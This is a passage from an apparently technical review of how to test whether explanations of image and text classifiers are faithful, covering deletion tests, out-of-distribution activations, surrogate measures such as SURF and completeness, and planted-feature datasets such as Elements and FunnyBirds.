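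Using the adapted network from the start avoids the question of whether it matches the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this for the language model RoBERTa. Training with masked words did not reduce its performance on any of 16 datasets, and an out-of-distribution test confirmed that masked text was in distribution for the trained model.

Larger deletions need another approach. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) continued training the model on pictures with many random holes, which covered up to a fixed share of each picture. During the test, they removed a random sample of the pixels an explanation marked as important, up to the same share. For example, if training removed at most 1,000 pixels per picture, and an explanation marks 4,000 pixels as important, the test removes at most 1,000 of them.

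To find out which test gives the right ranking, they degraded an explanation with known amounts of noise. The table shows how well each test recovered the order from least to most noise on CIFAR-100 when it removed the important pixels, where 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse.

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
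| Random partial deletion, no extra training | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For Grad-CAM explanations, plain deletion and ROAR mostly scored the noisier versions higher. Noise breaks up Grad-CAM's connected regions, which may explain the result for plain deletion. F-Fidelity did best but still made mistakes. Its limit controls how many pixels are missing but not how they are arranged. Training scatters the missing pixels across the image, while the test concentrates them in the regions the explanation marks as relevant, so the test images only roughly resemble the training images. The known order also assumes that the original explanation was good, since noise can't make a useless explanation much worse.

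### Regenerating the missing part

Generative models can fill a hole with realistic content without changing the network, but the filling can put the evidence back, as the previous section described. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, point out that a filled picture can also lie outside the training distribution even when it looks plausible to a person. They instead gave each altered picture an "inlier score" between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the training data, and reduced the influence of unfamiliar pictures on the explanation. This requires a reliable detector of unfamiliar pictures, which is hard to build.

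*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026), a study of networks that detect crimes and accidents in security footage, has some of the most careful controls. The researchers described each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, removed part of the graph, and had a diffusion model regenerate the video's features to match. They compared the result with features regenerated from the complete graph, so both versions had been through the diffusion model. Regeneration alone lowered the six detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they rank abnormal frames above normal ones, by at most 0.30 points.

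Removing the chains of events that led to outcomes lowered performance by 4.23 to 6.78 points. Removing the same number of random graph nodes had effects ranging from a 1.45-point improvement to a 1.13-point drop. On the typical video, the random deletions moved the features slightly further from the reference than the chain deletions did, so the size of the change alone can't explain the drop in performance.

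The control also exposed a bad design. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained the generator to push the features for the targeted deletion away from the reference, but did not include random deletions in that training. Random deletions then lowered one detector's performance by 42.48 points, while the targeted deletion did not lower it. The successful version isn't entirely neutral either, because they had trained the graph's numerical summary to change when the outcome chains disappeared. Without this training, both deletions had similarly small effects. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore interpret the drop as dependence on content controlled by the graph, not as the removal of a concept.

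### Unfamiliar patterns in hidden layers

Deleting concepts inside a network can create a combination of activations that the network never produces, even if each channel's value is ordinary on its own. This risk is easy to miss because many channels are often at zero anyway.

Take two channels that almost always rise and fall together, and a made-up score of

$$f = a_1 + a_2 - 2\max(0, a_2 - a_1).$$

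On ordinary pictures the last term is close to zero, because the two activations are nearly equal. If both are 2, each contributes 2 to a score of 4. Setting only channel 1 to zero lowers the score by 6 rather than 2, because the last term then subtracts another 4. Setting both to zero lowers it by only 4. Any step of concept flipping can create such mismatches, and the empty layer at the start of concept insertion may be even less like the activations seen in training.

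The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is. For activations $a$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ over ordinary inputs, it is

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

Suppose two channels each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean is then about 1 for the pattern (0, 0) and about 6.3 for (0, 2), although every value in both patterns is one standard deviation from its channel's mean.

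*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score other models' answers, flags activations whose distance from the mean is above 2. That threshold wouldn't suit a whole layer, because with 512 channels that follow a bell curve, ordinary inputs lie about 23 from the mean. It is safer to compare altered activations with those from real pictures that weren't used to estimate the mean and covariance. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses other measures, including maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a whole set of altered inputs with a set of real ones.

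*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found unusual activations across a wide range of methods for altering hidden layers, and distinguished harmless cases from pernicious ones. A pernicious change activates a mechanism that ordinary inputs don't, like the last term in the example. The software library *reward-lens* labels an unusual activation pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores. This threshold can only flag possible cases, because removing real evidence also has a large effect.

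*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests such detectors more rigorously by adding pathways to a real model. These pathways have no effect when the model runs on the benchmark's normal inputs, so researchers know which interventions are misleading.

### Borrowing activations from another picture

Another option is to replace activations with those from a real input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this activation patching and recommends combining it with controls that replace unrelated activations. But a value from a real input can still form an unrealistic combination with the activations left in place. If channel 1 takes a value of 0 from another picture while channel 2 stays at 2, the result is the same strange pattern as before. Replacing both channels avoids this pattern, but then we can't separate their effects. If two concepts always occur together, we can't use realistic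 inputs to find out which one the network uses.

A study of deepfake detectors, which decide whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated, transferred a full set of concepts at once. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, split the activations in a late layer into a base, where every concept is at its detection threshold, and coefficients for 16 concepts. They then combined one picture's base with another picture's coefficients:

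$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{base, source}} + S^{\top}u_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $S$ holds the concept directions and $u$ the coefficients. The network's prediction for the combination matched its prediction for the picture that supplied the coefficients in 87.34 per cent of cases. Unlike setting concepts to zero one by one, this method keeps together coefficients that occurred together in a real picture. But the pairing of base and coefficients is still new, and Vanian and colleagues don't report how unusual it is.

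The percentage is also hard to judge without knowing how often the two pictures already had the same answer. If a detector called 80 per cent of pictures fake, random pairs would match 68 per cent of the time without any transfer. Pairs with different answers would be a better test. Vanian and colleagues also corrected 99.8 per cent of misclassified pictures by adding or removing selected concepts. This shows that the coefficients can control the answer, but the researchers chose the changes to produce the correct answer, and large enough changes in many other directions might have worked too.

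### What strange inputs can still reveal

One can reply that none of this makes a deletion test wrong, because a network's output for any input, even a half-black photograph, is a fact about the network. In the two-channel example, a test that activates the hidden term reveals a real part of the function.

Testing a model on inputs unlike its training data is enough to evaluate some claims. Pictures with part of the view covered are the right test of how a classifier will behave when dirt covers part of a camera lens. A strange input can also disprove a universal claim. For example, if a network confidently classifies even one picture without a watermark as a carton, it is false that the network only does so when a watermark is present. And if an explanation is meant only to predict what happens when certain pixels turn black, turning them black is a fair test.

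The reply fails when the claim is about how the network handles ordinary pictures, as most class-level claims are. "It detects cartons by a watermark" describes what happens with real cartons, but the network may react to a black rectangle in a way that real cartons never trigger. The evidence is better if removing the watermark lowers the score much more than making holes of similar size and shape elsewhere. A flat curve needs the same care, because the hole itself could raise the "carton" score and cancel the drop from losing the watermark.

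## Checking whether concept scores reproduce the model's output

A surrogate is a simple function that computes class scores from the explanation alone, and researchers compare its scores with the network's. Suppose an explanation gives stripes a relevance of 5 for "zebra" and legs a relevance of 2. Adding them gives 7, so if the network's score is 12, the explanation is incomplete. This comparison avoids the problems that deletion tests create by altering the picture or the network's activations. It needs no baseline value and uses ordinary pictures.

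The idea goes back at least to *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. It required an explanation to match the model near the input in question, and warned that a good match there doesn't imply a good match elsewhere. Kumar and Ahuja extend the requirement to all inputs:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[d\big(f(x),\, s(E(x))\big)\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for picture $x$, $E(x)$ is the explanation, $s$ is the surrogate and $d$ is a distance between two outputs.

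Surrogates can miss an error that deletion would catch. If stripes and hooves appear together in every picture and the network uses only the stripes, an explanation that credits the hooves can still reproduce every score. Deleting the hooves would expose the mistake, but only by creating a combination of concepts that is absent from the network's training data.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, used a surrogate to find out whether a set of concepts is sufficient. They measured how closely each part of an input matched each concept direction and set weak matches to zero. They then trained a small neural network to turn these concept scores back into the layer's activations, and ran the rest of the original model on the result. Completeness compares the accuracy of this surrogate with the accuracy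 of the model:

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the model's accuracy, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing.

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which only the full set of concepts is useful. The output is 1 when an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Completeness is 1 for the full set but falls to 0 if any one concept is left out of the set, because that concept determines whether the total is odd or even.

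Yeh and colleagues also found four concepts in a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90 per cent accuracy. Their completeness was 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89 per cent if guessing gets half the reviews right. They divided the completeness among the concepts using Shapley values, a method they call ConceptSHAP. The concept for blunt complaints ("worst", "awful") received 0.280 and the one for milder complaints 0.306. But when they added phrases of each kind to the reviews, the blunt ones lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103 and the milder ones only to 0.364. A concept's share of completeness therefore doesn't measure how much it changes the output. They suggest that the milder concept catches weakly negative reviews that the blunt one misses.

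Completeness also counts correct labels instead of agreement with the model. Suppose a model misclassifies pictures 1 to 20 out of 100, while the surrogate misclassifies pictures 21 to 40. Both label 80 pictures correctly, so completeness is 1, although they agree on only 60.

The more serious problem is that a flexible surrogate can learn rules for predicting the output that the explanation doesn't give. Yeh and colleagues trained one with 500 hidden units, enough to learn complicated ways of combining concepts. In the odd-number example, a person who sees a list of equally important concepts still can't predict the output without knowing the rule. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate represents the mental arithmetic a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction, so it should be as simple as possible.

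How much a more flexible reconstruction helps depends on the case. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) used five methods to find concepts in a ResNet50, then rebuilt the class scores from those concepts. Replacing the ordinary reconstruction with fitted functions reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent. Neither approach uses the importance scores, so wrong importance scores would not have affected either result.

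### A surrogate that uses the importances

SURF, short for Surrogate Faithfulness, is Kumar and Ahuja's alternative. They wanted a simple surrogate that uses every part of the explanation, with errors counted over all classes and not just the correct one. For class $i$, it computes

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}(x),$$

where $c_{i,k}(x)$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the picture and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance for the class. The formula copies the network's final layer, which is also a weighted sum. SURF has no parameters to train.

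The importances stay the same for every picture, so SURF tests something close to a class-level statement that the score for a class is the sum of the concepts weighted by these importances.

It reports two errors. With $C$ classes, logits $y_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, these are

$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|,$$

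averaged over the test pictures. The probability error is the share of probability that the surrogate puts on the wrong classes, from 0 to 1. Each error covers a weakness in the other. Adding 3 to every logit gives a logit error of 3 but changes no probabilities. Getting only the top class wrong by 3 can shift a lot of probability, but with 101 classes it adds just 0.03 to the logit error.

### Perfect and random explanations

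To compare SURF with earlier measures, Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. In the perfect explanation, each class has one concept, whose direction and importance come from the network's final-layer weights. For a worse explanation, they replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and for the worst, they randomised the directions as well.

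One earlier measure comes from ICE, a concept method that factorises a layer much as CRAFT does. ICE rebuilds the layer from the concepts, then applies the network's original final layer. The other measure uses a surrogate trained by Yeh and colleagues. Each table cell gives the probability error, followed by the share of pictures for which the surrogate and the network predicted the same class.

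| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0 / 100% | 0.862 / 97.5% | 0.883 / 1.3% |
| ICE's measure | 0 / 100% | 0 / 100% | 0.882 / 3.3% |
| Trained surrogate | 0.865 / 9.0% | 0.865 / 9.0% | 0.125 / 97.6% |

ICE's measure still gives a perfect score when the importances are random because it never uses them. It can show that the concepts retain the necessary information, but not that the importances are right. The trained surrogate is a far worse measure because it scores a random explanation above a perfect one. Its logits for the random explanation were off by 168 on average, even though it usually predicted the right class.

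SURF passes the check, but an error of 0 was certain because the perfect explanation consists of the final layer's weights and SURF uses that layer's formula.

With random importances, the probability error jumped to 0.862, but the surrogate still chose the network's class for 97.5 per cent of pictures. Spreading probability too evenly across the classes can produce an error this large. For example, if the network gives its top class 89 per cent and a surrogate treats all 101 classes as equally likely, the error is about 0.88. The jump may therefore mean that the scores are much too flat, rather than that the concepts are wrong.

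### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven concept methods on the same ResNet50, with five concepts per class. One method was a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large shared list. The last row repeats the fully random explanation with one concept per class from the previous check.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
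|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| *Random explanation* | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They concluded that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best method puts almost a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and four have slightly larger logit errors than the random explanation.

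CRAFT does very poorly on this test despite its good deletion curves, but the two tests use its importances differently. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which were not designed as weights for a sum. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja took the importances from the network's final-layer weights, which are what SURF's formula requires. The benchmark therefore shows that a reader can't recover the prediction from a sum weighted by CRAFT's importances. It does not show that CRAFT ranks concepts in the wrong order, and a surrogate that matches the network's class for 90.6 per cent of pictures is clearly not random.

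Another cause, according to Kumar and Ahuja, is that most of these methods find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class, while SURF also applies those concepts to pictures of the other 100 classes, which they may describe poorly. The sparse autoencoder avoids this by sharing 505 directions among all classes, with five active at a time. Five MCD concepts can also carry more information than five CRAFT concepts, because one MCD concept can span several directions.

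The ranking did not hold for every task. When a different network predicted face attributes, MCD had a lower logit error than the sparse autoencoder (2.83 against 3.16). On a VGG11, the sparse autoencoder had a logit error of only 0.47 but a probability error of 0.567, so the same explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

On the ResNet50, HU-MCD had lower errors than MCD when both used few concepts, but MCD had lower errors as the number grew. HU-MCD's better results in the earlier deletion tests therefore don't settle which of the two explanations matches the network better. Both methods improved steadily with more concepts before levelling off, while ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved little or got worse.

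SURF works only at the final linear layer. Researchers often compute concept relevance in hidden layers, where the activations still pass through several non-linear steps. A fixed weighted sum cannot be expected to reproduce those steps.

### Adding up is not enough

Using the sum of a hidden layer's LRP relevances as a surrogate for the model's output doesn't test whether the relevances are faithful, because conservation guarantees that the sum matches the class score, biases aside. The toy network from the beginning had a score of 8 and relevances of 4.5, 4 and −0.5, but relevances of 0, 0 and 8 or of −100, 50 and 58 have the same total. Anyone who knows the score can split it arbitrarily and pass the test without looking at the network.

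The explanation already contains the answer. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a related problem, label leakage. If a method uses the true label to compute an explanation, a few selected features can predict the label better than all the features, because the method has left out features that pointed to other classes. Using the predicted label instead can leak the prediction in the same way.

A correct total can also depend on a leftover. MCD's relevances add up to the class score only if they include a part for everything outside the named concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues measure how much the concepts cover by

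$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w_{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2},$$

where $w$ is the class's weight vector and $w_{\perp}$ is the part that lies outside the concepts. They explained a picture of a police van with enough concepts to reach 0.5, so half of the squared length of the weights remained in the leftover. Kumar and Ahuja set this part to zero in their benchmark because a reader can't interpret it.

Coverage also depends only on the weights, so it can be misleading for a particular picture. Suppose the weights are 3 and 4 and the only concept covers the first. Coverage is then 9/25, or 0.36, but the concept supplies the whole score for a picture with activations of 2 and 0, and none of it for a picture with activations of 0 and 2.

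Relevances can add up exactly to the output of the wrong model. Suppose that the network's score is 8, the score from a layer rebuilt out of concepts is 6, and two concepts have relevances of 4 and 2. The relevances add up to the rebuilt score but fall 2 short of the network's score. Kůr and colleagues prove that the typical error of the sum is at most the error from rebuilding the layer plus the error from adding the relevances. When everything after the concepts is linear, the error from adding is zero, which leaves only the difference between the rebuilt model and the original.

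*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason for caution. For reasonably flexible models, methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether increasing a feature would raise the output. A method is complete if its relevances add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline. It is linear if, for a model that only adds up separate feature effects, it assigns each feature its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

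An example with one feature shows why. The feature is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the current input, and the score is 0 at the baseline and 8 now. The score may have risen steadily and still be rising, or it may have peaked at 10 and be falling. A complete method gives the feature a relevance of 8 in both cases. LRP has no baseline, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but its conserved total doesn't determine whether the score is rising or falling either.

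### A network built to add up

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds additivity into the network itself. It places a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier, so that the later layers receive only the autoencoder's concepts. Those layers have no biases, and each multiplies its inputs by weights that depend on the input. The class score is therefore an exact sum of concept contributions, even when the concepts come from an early layer. In one image of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the score. Accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 per cent lower than in similar networks without the autoencoder.

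This removes the gap between the rebuilt model and the original, because the network computes its answer from the concepts. But a concept's contribution still doesn't measure how much the output would change without it. For example, one of these units might have weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and activations of 3 and 4. The unit multiplies its weighted sum by how closely the activations match the direction of the weights. Here the match is perfect, so the output is 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second activation to zero lowers the match to 0.6 and the output to 1.08, a drop of 3.92, which is more than the second activation's contribution of 3.2.

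Besides using the sum, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution and found sharper drops than when they ordered them by saliency or Sobol indices. In one block, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. They traced this to a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. When they protected those concepts from deletion, the contributions still gave the best order.

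### Testing a class average on new pictures

LRP's relevances for one picture have to add up to the network's score for that picture. A class average doesn't have to match the scores of pictures outside the sample it was computed from, so it can be wrong about them. Suppose that over a sample of pictures one concept has a mean activation of 2 and a mean relevance of 6, while another has a mean activation of 4 and a mean relevance of 2. Dividing relevance by activation gives 3 points per unit of the first concept and 0.5 per unit of the second. For a new picture with activations of 1 and 4, these rates predict a score of 5. If the network's score is 9, the prediction is off by 4.

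The test needs a control, because a summary can predict a score less accurately than guessing the mean. The mean score in the sample was 8, and guessing 8 for the new picture would have been off by only 1. The test also has to use a hidden layer. In the final layer, relevance is activation times a fixed weight, so dividing mean relevance by mean activation recovers that weight and the prediction is always correct.

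*A-FMI* (2021) averages channel importances over the training images to get a prototype for each class, then uses an image's importances to assign it to a class. If the assigned class matches the target class, the explanation counts as faithful. This test is vulnerable to label leakage, because importances computed for the class the network has already chosen may reveal that class even if the prototype is poor. A matching class is also weak evidence that the sizes of the importances are correct.

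*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) provides some direct evidence of what averaging loses. It compared relevances for individual sentences with averaged ones, using features from a sparse autoencoder, and checked both against deletion in 100 sentences. The individual relevances were better at identifying which features mattered and at predicting whether each one raised or lowered the output. Among features active in the sentence, they were still better at predicting direction but no better at identifying important features.

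## Datasets with planted features

Datasets with planted features are meant to provide a known right answer, which most tests of explanations lack. Researchers generate pictures, label them by a fixed rule such as "yes if the picture contains a cross", train a network on them, and check whether an explanation of the network picks out the cross. This works only if the network follows the rule, which is not easy to establish.

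### Five shapes that decide the labels

Yeh and colleagues scattered up to 15 different shapes over a blank picture. Each shape has an even chance of appearing, independently of the others, in a random place and one of seven random colours. Every picture has 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend only on the first five shapes. These are some of the rules:

| Label | "Yes" if |
|---|---|
| 9 | shape 3 is present |
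| 2 | shape 2, 3 or 4 is present |
| 11 | shapes 3 and 5 are both absent |
| 4 | exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present |

(Label 13 has the same rule as label 4, so there are really only 14 different rules.)

Yeh and colleagues trained a network on these pictures and used several methods to find five concept directions in it. Eight graduate students judged each method. For each direction, they looked at the ten image patches that matched it best and chose the shape the patches had in common. The researchers also calculated an alignment score, which measures how accurately the directions predict whether each of the five shapes is present when each shape is paired with a suitable direction. Guessing would score about 0.5, because each shape is present half the time.

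| Method | Correct shapes, out of 5 | Shapes agreed on, out of 5 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.876 |
| k-means clustering | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.864 |
| ACE, using square patches | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.741 |

The students agreed with one another more often than they answered correctly. With ACE, they typically gave the same answer for more than four of the five directions, but only three answers were correct. The weaker methods found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one direction, or found a shape that doesn't affect any label.

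This experiment tests only whether a method finds the right concepts. The rules would also make it possible to test whether the method gives those concepts the right importance for each label.

### Elements and the red triangles

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called Elements. Each picture contains four objects, and each object combines three concepts (a colour, a shape and a texture). The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures, with a class for every combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". A small convolutional network reached 99.98 per cent accuracy on pictures held back from training.

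Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that a rule for labelling pictures doesn't by itself establish what the network has learned. They argue, however, that with so many classes, the network can't tell all the combinations of concepts apart without representing each concept separately.

They used the dataset to examine TCAV, which gives one number for each pair of concept and class. This TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the class score. Random directions usually have a TCAV score of about 0.5, so a higher value suggests that the concept supports the class, and a lower value suggests that the concept counts against the class.

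In a version of the dataset where all combinations were equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers for the class "striped triangles", as they should. In another version, triangles could still have any colour but nothing else could be red, and "red" scored high too. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading. They think the network is unlikely to use the colour, because it recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles.

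They may well be right, because TCAV learns the direction for "red" from pictures of red objects, and here those are all triangles. But the accuracy figure isn't enough to show that they are. In this version, every red striped object is a triangle, so red is excellent evidence of a striped triangle. A network could recognise green and blue triangles by their shape and red ones partly by their colour without making a mistake. A better check would be to draw a red striped square and a blue striped square. If the red one got a higher score for "striped triangles", the network would be using the colour, at least on a picture unlike its training data.

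### Why accuracy doesn't show what a network uses

Many planted-feature tests rest on this argument:

1. The label depends on the planted feature.
2. The network predicts the label accurately.
3. Therefore, the network uses the planted feature.

The first premise is true by construction, and researchers can measure the second. The conclusion still doesn't follow if another feature tends to occur with the planted one.

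*Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) adds such companions to the shapes dataset. Shape 6, which affects no label, agrees with shape 1 with a probability that the researchers choose: both are present or both are absent. Suppose the probability is 90 per cent and the label is simply "shape 1 is present". A network that looks only at shape 6 will be right 90 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 99 per cent rules it out. But consider a network with the score

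$$f = 0.8\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_6,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_6$ are 1 if the shape is present and 0 if it is absent, and the answer is "yes" above 0.5. This network is always right, because the score is at least 0.8 with shape 1 and at most 0.2 without it. Yet it uses shape 6. A faithful explanation of a picture with both shapes gives them relevances of 0.8 and 0.2, while one that merely repeats the dataset's rule gives 1 and 0. Grading against the planted answer would favour the wrong explanation.

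*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) objects that when the correct answers are taken from a dataset, an explanation may be blamed for something the network never learned. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) warns that an image network need not use the features that people consider important. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) therefore distinguish ground truth about the features that determine the label in the data from ground truth about the features that influence the network's output. A faithful explanation must match the latter, even if the network relies on a spurious correlation.

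A recent dataset shows how far apart the two can be. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, drew 16 made-up concepts as distinct patterns on a tiled background. Four of them affect no class. The other 12 appear in six rules, two for each of three classes. A picture belongs to the class "Kallow" if it satisfies either of these:

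- It contains Alorn or Vornex, and Krad or Zandool, but none of Guffit, Smeek, Hebda and Wexil.
- It contains Alorn or Vornex, and Frib or Voop, but none of Krad, Zandool, Heffix and Sorbax.

The FLUENT method takes features from a network already trained on other pictures. It trains a classifier and 16 separate concept detectors on those features, then selects the rule that best fits the predicted class and concepts. With the best of 12 networks, it selected the correct rule for 96.7 per cent of 300 test pictures.

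With one ResNet50, the classifier classified only 39.0 per cent of the pictures correctly, little better than guessing among three classes. FLUENT still selected the correct rule for 69.7 per cent of the pictures, so for at least 30 per cent it gave the correct rule even though the classifier had predicted the wrong class. Those explanations were right about the picture, but they can't have described how the classifier reached its answer.

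Mirhaji and colleagues state that FLUENT doesn't reconstruct the classifier's reasoning, so this is not a failure by their own standard. They also note that they did not rule out shortcuts in the background. Their numbers are an example of why recovering a planted rule is weak evidence of faithfulness unless someone has checked that the network follows the rule.

### Measuring the network's response first

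One remedy is to modify the dataset so that a model can perform well only by following a known mechanism. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes tests of this kind on text. This helps, but a model may still make some use of other clues, like the network that gave shape 6 a fifth of its score.

A more direct remedy is to change only the planted feature and measure the network's response before grading any explanation. In the example with two shapes, erasing only shape 1 lowers the score by 0.8, and erasing only shape 6 lowers it by 0.2. Explanations are then graded against these measurements instead of the dataset's rule. The training data must include some pictures in which one shape appears without the other, because otherwise the altered pictures fall outside the training distribution.

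*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset built for this purpose. Each of its 50 artificial bird species has a different combination of parts, drawn at random from the 2,592 possible combinations of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, with varied lighting, viewpoints and background objects.

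To remove a beak, they render the scene again without it. The picture then shows whatever was behind the beak, so they need no grey patch or baseline value. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so that incomplete birds resemble the training data, and counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as a correct answer.

To grade an explanation, they add up the relevance inside each part and compare the order of the parts with the order of the drops in the class score when each part is removed. The single-deletion score is

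$$\text{SD} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation over the test pictures. A perfect order scores 1, and an unrelated order scores 0.5 on average. If an explanation swaps the two most important parts and gets the other three right, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95.

This answer key could not have come from the definition of the species. All five parts define a species, but among 50 species drawn at random, the tail, wings and beak alone would be enough to identify about four in five. An accurate network can therefore largely ignore feet and eyes. Hesse and colleagues allow for this with further measures. In one, they keep only the parts that an explanation marks as important and check whether the network still gives the same answer.

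They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The methods tended to find the important parts, but none of the combinations reliably ranked those parts by importance. BagNet, a network that classifies pictures from small patches, had the highest overall score, and a version of LRP for vision transformers came second. The ranking of the methods again changed between networks.

The dataset also exposed a problem with ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers by matching patches of a picture to typical patches from the training data. In 1,000 such matches, only 510 pairs of patches touched the same part of the bird, and 26.3 per cent of the patches from the test pictures touched no part of the bird.

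Re-rendering the scene addresses both the baseline problem and the off-distribution problem, but the answer key still comes from a deletion test. Because that test removes one part at a time, it misses parts that can stand in for each other. The key also covers only features that someone thought to vary. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine explanation methods and found significant limitations.

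Another way to get reference explanations that are true to the model is to use a model simple enough to interpret directly. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* describes tests that use logistic regression, where a feature's correct relevance is its weight times its value. But LRP computes exactly this product for logistic regression, so it would pass these tests automatically.

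### When a correct relevance looks wrong

Suppressors, which only help a model cancel noise in another feature, cause trouble even when the network works exactly as intended. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal case. Let $Y$ be the label, let $x_2$ be independent of it, and let $x_1 = Y - x_2$. The best linear model adds the two features:

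$$f = x_1 + x_2 = Y.$$

These two made-up pictures both have a label of 1. In a linear model like this one, LRP assigns each feature a relevance equal to its contribution to the sum.

| | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Picture B | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of absolute values | 3 | 3 | |

Only $x_1$ is linked to the label, so the planted answer gives it all the credit. The explanation of picture A matches this answer poorly, since it assigns −2 to $x_1$ and +3 to $x_2$, but it describes the model correctly. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the score from 1 to −2, a drop equal to the relevance assigned to $x_2$.

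The signed means match the planted answer and the means of the absolute values don't, but this is partly luck. If $x_2$ averaged 5 instead of 0, the mean relevances for this class would be −4 and 5.

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They argue that most of the conclusions people draw from explanations require this. A hiring model that puts a large weight on sex, for instance, may be using it as evidence about the applicant or to remove its effect from another feature. This is a good reason not to read relevance as evidence about the label. As a test of faithfulness, however, the requirement would mark an explanation as wrong when it accurately shows that the model uses a feature not associated with the label.

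It is unclear whether the model in this example "uses" $x_2$. Suppose $x_2$ measures the lighting. Changing $x_2$ alone changes the score. But if someone changes the lighting in the scene and renders it again, $x_1$ shifts by the same amount as $x_2$ in the opposite direction, so the score stays the same and the lighting gets an importance of zero. Both results are true of the model, but they measure the effects of different changes, so a planted-feature test should specify which effect it measures.

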